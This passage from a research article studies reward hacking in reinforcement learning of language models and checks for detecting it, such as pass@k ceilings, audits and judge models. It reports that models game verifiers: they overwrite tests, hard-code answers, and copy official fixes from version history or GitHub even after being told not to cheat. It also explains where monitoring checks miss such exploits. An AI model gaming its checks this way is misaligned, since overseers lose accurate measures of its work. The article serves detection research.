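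This is only a rough guide. The base models in the main experiment gave each wrong answer mostly on the problems that accepted it, which weakens the push against it from the other problems. In GRPO runs, the hack fraction started to rise once about 27% of the problems shared the wrong answer, well below the simple threshold. Li and colleagues found other effects of shared weights about as large as this one.

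Giving every problem its own copy of the network confirmed that sharing one network was responsible. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When all 64 did, the hack fraction fell by 0.09 from its starting value, and accuracy reached 96%.

The outcome also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction over ten runs with Adam, a common update method.

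| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All 64 share one wrong answer | Final reward when all share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 | 1.000 |

The hack fraction of 0.160 comes from the second row. Li and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best reward, as a trainer without access to the true answers might do. The median of the ten runs in that row was 0.11, below the starting value. In the third row, all ten runs ended with more hacking than they started with. At every learning rate in the table, sharing the wrong answer across all the problems led to more hacking than limiting it to one problem. A trainer could not tell from the reward whether hacking had gone up or down.

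None of the three versions of the check would help here. Judging by how the researchers built the base model, the verifier would accept about 5% of the model's answers even on the hardest problem. The model's pass@256 is therefore practically 100%, and no reward could exceed it. Version B's list of problems to monitor would be empty. The base model answers the hardest problem correctly about 1% of the time, so with 256 attempts, version C's list would probably be empty too, even under a trusted verifier.

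The number of wrong answers a verifier accepts is also an unreliable measure of the danger. Li and colleagues trained a base model with a verifier that made both kinds of error, and they repaired the verifier in two ways. One repair removed a wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed 64 wrong answers that each worked on one problem. Each repair removed 64 accepted errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the others. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The reward was at least 0.97 in all these cases.

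A KL penalty holds the mix in place, as the theory predicts, but this can be harmful. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, ordinary training almost eliminated the errors, while a penalty of β = 0.3 kept them at their starting share and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies could disagree because the false positives in Zhang's tests are specific to each task, while the trick in Countdown-Code, editing the test file, works on every problem. They present this as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely the errors in Zhang's tests work. Zhang's false positives also stayed level, whereas the small model's task-specific errors declined.

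Language models that act as verifiers may be especially prone to shared errors. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic reasoning openers, with no solution, fooled Llama-3-70B in 80.6% of cases on average and Qwen2.5-72B in 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. An empty answer that passes on four problems out of five would exceed the simple threshold until the acceptance rate reached 80%. If a base model wrote such an answer in 2% of its attempts, 256 attempts would include at least one on 99% of problems, and the ceiling would rise to cover most of the exploit's gains.

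### Hacking problems the model can solve

Hacking can also stay below the ceiling without inherited errors, if a model learns a new exploit and uses it on problems it could have solved honestly. *SimHack* (2026) includes two sets of LeetCode problems that a model can either solve honestly or exploit. In the first, which has 992 problems, an answer can overwrite the checks that test it. In the second, which has 950, the prompt shows example tests, and a model can write their expected outputs into its program.

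GRPO can push a model towards an exploit even on a problem the model solves honestly half the time. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two use an exploit that always works and six are honest attempts, three of which succeed. The verifier accepts five of the eight, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each rejected one gets −1.29. The exploit averages +0.77, while the honest attempts average −0.26. The update reinforces each honest success as strongly as each hack, but it also discourages the honest approach each time an attempt fails.

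Countdown-Code shows that this is a practical risk. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on most puzzles, though it learned to solve the same kind of puzzle honestly in the clean run.

Moya and colleagues combined an inherited error with solvable problems in one experiment. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture that included hacks, trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds totaling only 320 rollouts, and measured the results on test prompts.

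| Share of answers | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The same three changes appeared in all five seeds, and a second fine-tuning mixture gave a similar result, with correct answers falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. Before GRPO, accepted wrong answers were more common than correct ones under both mixtures, so the growth of hacking fits the rule that the more common accepted answer increases its lead. The growth can't be attributed to that rule alone, because the model shares its weights across prompts.

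All three versions would probably miss this collapse. If success rates were similar across prompts, the starting model's pass@8 would be over 99.9% under the deployed verifier and about 95% under a trusted one. Its pass@16 under the trusted verifier would be 99.7%. Version C would have almost no prompts to monitor, because the model could solve nearly all of them before training made it stop solving them.

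Whether each version can catch an exploit therefore depends on what the base model had already done on the same problem.

| What happens | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inherited error spreads on a problem the base model also solves honestly | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| An inherited error spreads on a problem the base model never solves honestly | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it, but would flag the base model too |
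| The model learns an exploit and uses it on a problem the base model solves honestly | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The model learns an exploit and uses it on a problem where the base model had no accepted answer | Flags it only if average reward passes the ceiling | Flags it | Flags it |

The way developers select training tasks can make the cases that the check misses more common. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) prepared tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. They removed every task that a strong agent built on GPT-5.4 failed in both of two attempts, because such tasks were too hard or didn't run properly. That filter keeps tasks whose verifiers accept bad work, since the agent passes them easily. They therefore reviewed the tasks for quality before filtering, and found at least one problem, such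 as a weak verifier or a mismatched task description, in more than 60% of them. A developer who used only the solvability filter would shorten version B's list but keep the weak verifiers.

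## Interpreting a flag, and the other checks available

Version B of the check flags a problem when the verifier rejected every answer from the base model but accepts one from the model in training. The share of these flags that point to hacking depends on how many of the problems the base model never solved the trained model learns to solve honestly, and how many it learns to pass with an exploit.

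The base model never solved 656 of the Omni-MATH training problems. Suppose that during training the model solves 5% of them (about 33) through legitimate learning, and an exploit gets wrong answers accepted on another 10% (about 66). Version B would then flag about 99 problems, and about two-thirds of those flags would be hacks. Without the exploit, it would flag about 33 problems, all of them false alarms.

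If honest training lets the model pass a share h of the listed problems and an exploit lets it pass a separate share e, then e/(h + e) of the flags are hacks.

| Honest training opens | No exploit | Exploit opens 1% | Exploit opens 10% | Exploit opens 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 5% | 0% | 17% | 67% | 91% |
| 21% | 0% | 5% | 32% | 70% |

The bottom row uses the highest share any RL-trained model reached on MATH-Beyond. In a real run, 99 flags could also come from legitimate training that made 15% of the list solvable, so someone has to read the answers.

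Luck adds more false alarms. If the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to $k^{-0.25}$, an unchanged model would pass about 97 of the 656 problems for the first time during the run's roughly 230 attempts at each. The run would then raise about 196 flags, and only one in three would be a hack.

Even so, an exploit of this size is easy to find, because a random sample of eight flagged answers would include at least one hack 96% of the time. If a random sample of 30 contains none, hacks probably make up less than 10% of the flagged answers.

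A flag from version A, which compares average reward with the ceiling, gives a minimum for how much reward needs explaining but doesn't identify specific answers to inspect. If reward reaches 80% against a ceiling of 67.2%, at least 12.8% of all rollouts must be accepted answers to problems the base model never solved. Those answers could still be legitimate solutions.

### Regrading the trained model directly

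The main objection to the check is that anyone able to audit flagged answers already has a trusted way to grade them. They could use it to measure the share of the trained model's accepted answers that fail. This measurement needs no base-model samples, no choice of k, and no assumption about how much honest training can improve the model.

The objection is decisive where trusted grading takes little compute, as with running a stricter test suite on every accepted program. The pass@k check can be worth running only where trusted grading is scarce.

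Stricter tests are hard to produce automatically. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write extra tests for 11 software tasks that needed repair. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed the task's own reference solution. A language-model judge that read the tests without running them had approved repairs to 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan reran eight of the approved tests and confirmed only one.

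Hidden tests can also miss bad solutions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and held back up to 30% of the tests for each. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, submitted seven solutions that passed the visible tests by hard-coding answers or using shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general. The hidden tests caught four of the seven. Two legitimate attempts also failed the hidden tests.

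Language-model judges did better on the same problems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on the unambiguous ones. But the set contained only 12 confirmed cases, and a judge that misses one case in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. The researchers also read only the submissions that at least one detector had flagged, plus a few others, so they could have overlooked cases that every detector missed.

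When an expert or an expensive model has to do the grading, it matters which answers they grade. Suppose the exploit has just appeared in the Omni-MATH run and produces one accepted answer on each of its 66 problems during one pass through the training set. At a success rate of 42.5%, that pass yields about 6,900 accepted answers. A grader would have to read about 310 of them at random to have a 95% chance of seeing a hack, but only eight if they read only version B's flags, even with the false alarms from luck.

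The check loses its advantage over random sampling once hacking is common. If 30% of accepted answers are hacks, nine chosen at random will very likely include at least one, and a random sample also covers the problems that version B ignores. The check is therefore most useful early in a run, when exploits are still rare.

### A procedure for using the check

1. Before training, sample the base model on every training problem with the same prompt, settings and verifier that the run will use. Several times as many attempts per problem as the run will make is ideal, though this costs more sampling than the run itself.
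2. List the never-solved problems and remove any with broken tests or a wrong answer key. Read the accepted answers on problems with only one or two successes, because they may already contain an exploit.
3. During the run, save the first accepted rollouts on each listed problem.
4. Audit those rollouts as they arrive, using the most trusted grading available. Audit a small random sample of the other accepted answers too.
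5. Sample the base model again on the listed problems, with as many attempts as the run has made so far. Subtract its new passes from the number of flags to estimate how many flags luck does not explain.
6. If the audit finds an exploit, repair the verifier, regrade the saved base-model samples and draw up a new list. Resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread.

The third and fourth steps can give a warning well before hacking takes over. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against language-model verifiers, some of which accepted strings such as a lone opening bracket as correct answers. In the runs where the model learned to exploit such a string, the string had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before hacking visibly rose. Reading even the first few rewarded answers would have exposed the loophole.

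Their results also show why the list should include problems the base model rarely solved, as well as those it never solved. They built one training set from hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and another from easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, a string took hold on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. Version B would have no problems to monitor in the hard set, because the base model had solved every one at least once. The auditor would therefore look for sudden rises in the success rates of rarely solved problems as well as for first passes.

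### Other signals of hacking

Each of the other available signals needs something different from the trainer.

| Signal | When it is available | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New passes on never-solved problems | During training | Many base-model samples per problem and someone to read the flagged answers |
| Distance from an earlier model | During training | Logged answers and their probabilities under both models |
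| Estimated rate of a rare exploit | During training | Examples of the exploit and a second fine-tuned model |
| How often the model uses a trick × how often the verifier accepts it | Before training | A list of known tricks and a few thousand samples |
| Higher pass rates on weakly tested tasks | After training | An audit of the tests and independent difficulty ratings |
| Review of groups of rollouts | During training | Judge models running alongside training |
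| A jump on only one benchmark | During training | Other benchmarks that need the same skill but lack the loophole |

Verdicts alone can't show which accepted answers are wrong, and Moya and colleagues prove that verdicts alone aren't enough to correct the problem either. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, X and Y. In one scenario X is correct and Y is a hack, and in the other X is the hack and Y is correct. The training record is the same in both, so any rule that uses only the record must make the same adjustment. If it makes Y less likely, it suppresses a hack in the first scenario and a correct answer in the second.

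They then use audits to supply the missing information. Let $p_H$ be the probability of a hack, and let the training gradient be the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Their method adds a correction

$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

where $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that increases hacking fastest, estimated from audited answers, and λ sets the strength of the correction. $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance rises. With acceptance unaffected, any fall in hacking that the correction causes comes with an equal rise in correct answers.

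They tested the correction on a task of replacing digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Ordinary GRPO had reached 99.4% acceptance but 2.2% correctness on this task. The correction raised correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

The prompts contained one obvious shortcut, a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so a few audits could reveal almost every hack. A run with dozens of rare exploits would be much harder to audit. The guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces, and auditing only version B's flags would not do that.

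#### Distance from an earlier model

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new model would score from episodes that an older model has already produced. It gives each logged episode a weight $w_i$, the new model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. If the models behave very differently, a few episodes carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this, as a share of the n logged episodes:

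$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether a collapse in this number reveals hacking. The experiment used a half-billion-parameter model that played Wordle with 156 possible words. Seven attempts to train a model to hack using GRPO and flawed rewards all failed. The author instead fine-tuned models on games by a scripted player that collected the flawed reward and avoided or delayed solving the puzzle.

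An effective sample size below 0.05 counted as an alarm. The last column gives the share of the new model's moves that the old model would almost never make.

| New model | Effective sample size | Moves the old model almost never makes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign variant of the old model | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on a flawed reward but not hacking | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 1% |
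| Three hacking models | 0.00 | 15% to 16% |
| Model first certified as hacking, later retracted | 0.00 | 12% |

The alarm went off for all three hacking models, but also for the much better player, though not for the worse one. In a comparison of one hacking model with a benign model at a similar distance from the old model, none of six statistics tracked the gap between flawed and true scores clearly better than it tracked that distance.

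The share of unlikely moves separated the groups better, and the author proposes it as a candidate signal. But the retracted model had the same share as the worse player, even though its true score had not fallen in repeat runs. The study covers one small game, one random seed and one flawed reward. The ceiling check has the same basic weakness, because a model that has really improved also departs from its starting point.

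#### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

A related method tries to measure an exploit before it is common enough to appear in ordinary samples. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned a copy of a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning. The copy then wrote reasoning that led towards the exploit, and the researchers gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. They counted how often the original model then exploited the grader, and corrected for how unlikely it was to write that opening itself.

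The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, ordinary sampling gave an exploit rate of about 0.03%, while this method gave 0.0000003%, about 100,000 times lower. The researchers found the reason by reading early exploits. At one checkpoint, 62.5% contained no words about exploiting anything, and the model had written code that happened to fool the grader. An auditor following step 4 should therefore judge whether an answer is correct, not look for signs of intent.

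The trend in the estimates did better. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six kinds of exploit that later became common from ten cases where none did. This test was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models with no training on exploits. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, and they say the method still needs testing in real RL runs.

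#### Predicting which trick a model will learn

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict hacking before training began. For each of 14 known tricks, they calculated an "exposure" by multiplying how often the starting model used the trick by how often the verifier accepted it. A trick that appears in 4% of answers and passes half the time earns about five rewards in a training step with 256 rollouts. A trick the model never uses has zero exposure, even if the verifier always accepts it.

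Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in hacking, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The verifier's acceptance rate alone predicted that trick in only six. No trick took hold if it started below about 1.9 expected rewards per step. Measuring how often the model used each trick took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the rollouts in one run.

But the researchers had to plant the tricks during fine-tuning, because their base model used any of the 14 in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. The method also requires a list of tricks to look for, whereas version B can flag a trick that nobody has listed. Base-model samples collected for a ceiling could supply the usage rates.

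#### Comparing tasks with weak and strong tests

Rajan's audit looked for signs of false passes in finished systems. A language model wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 14 of the tasks, at least one wrong patch passed the tests. Rajan then compared the pass rates of 134 systems that others had submitted to the benchmark on those 14 tasks and on the other 35. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, pass rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on those where a wrong patch had passed.

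The 95% interval is narrow, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, but it mostly reflects agreement among systems that all attempted the same tasks. The number of tasks limits the evidence more than the number of systems does. If average pass rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between groups of 14 and 35 tasks would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. The hackable tasks also came from only two software projects. Rajan didn't check whether the systems' accepted patches were wrong, so the hackable tasks may have been easier in ways not reflected in the ratings.

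Applied during training, the comparison could show whether reward rises faster on tasks with weak tests.

#### What developers do in practice

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model trained on more than 100 million rollouts. On software tasks, a judge model examined each submission that passed the tests and set the reward to zero if it found a successful hack. The developers also compared rollouts within groups to find suspicious passes and different grades on nearly identical patches. Different grades show that the verifier is unreliable even when nobody knows which grade is right, but this comparison can't reveal an error that the verifier makes every time.

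Other judges examined groups where every rollout failed to find out whether the task was hard or the grader was broken. The same review would be useful for a list of never-solved problems. The report gives no figures for how many hacks these methods caught or missed.

Comparing scores across benchmarks is a simpler check, and it worked at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run whose score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected hacking because scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. It found that the model was searching each project's version history for the official fix, which the benchmark's designers had left there.

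A jump on one benchmark can also reflect real improvement if training has taught a narrow skill, and an exploit that works everywhere would raise all the scores together. Poolside saw signs of this wider kind of exploit after it removed the version history. Agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, in package registries and in web archives, and the team found attempts to copy solutions on several benchmarks. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. Judge models were good at spotting tricks the team already knew about, but to find new ones the team relied on people and models continuing to read samples.
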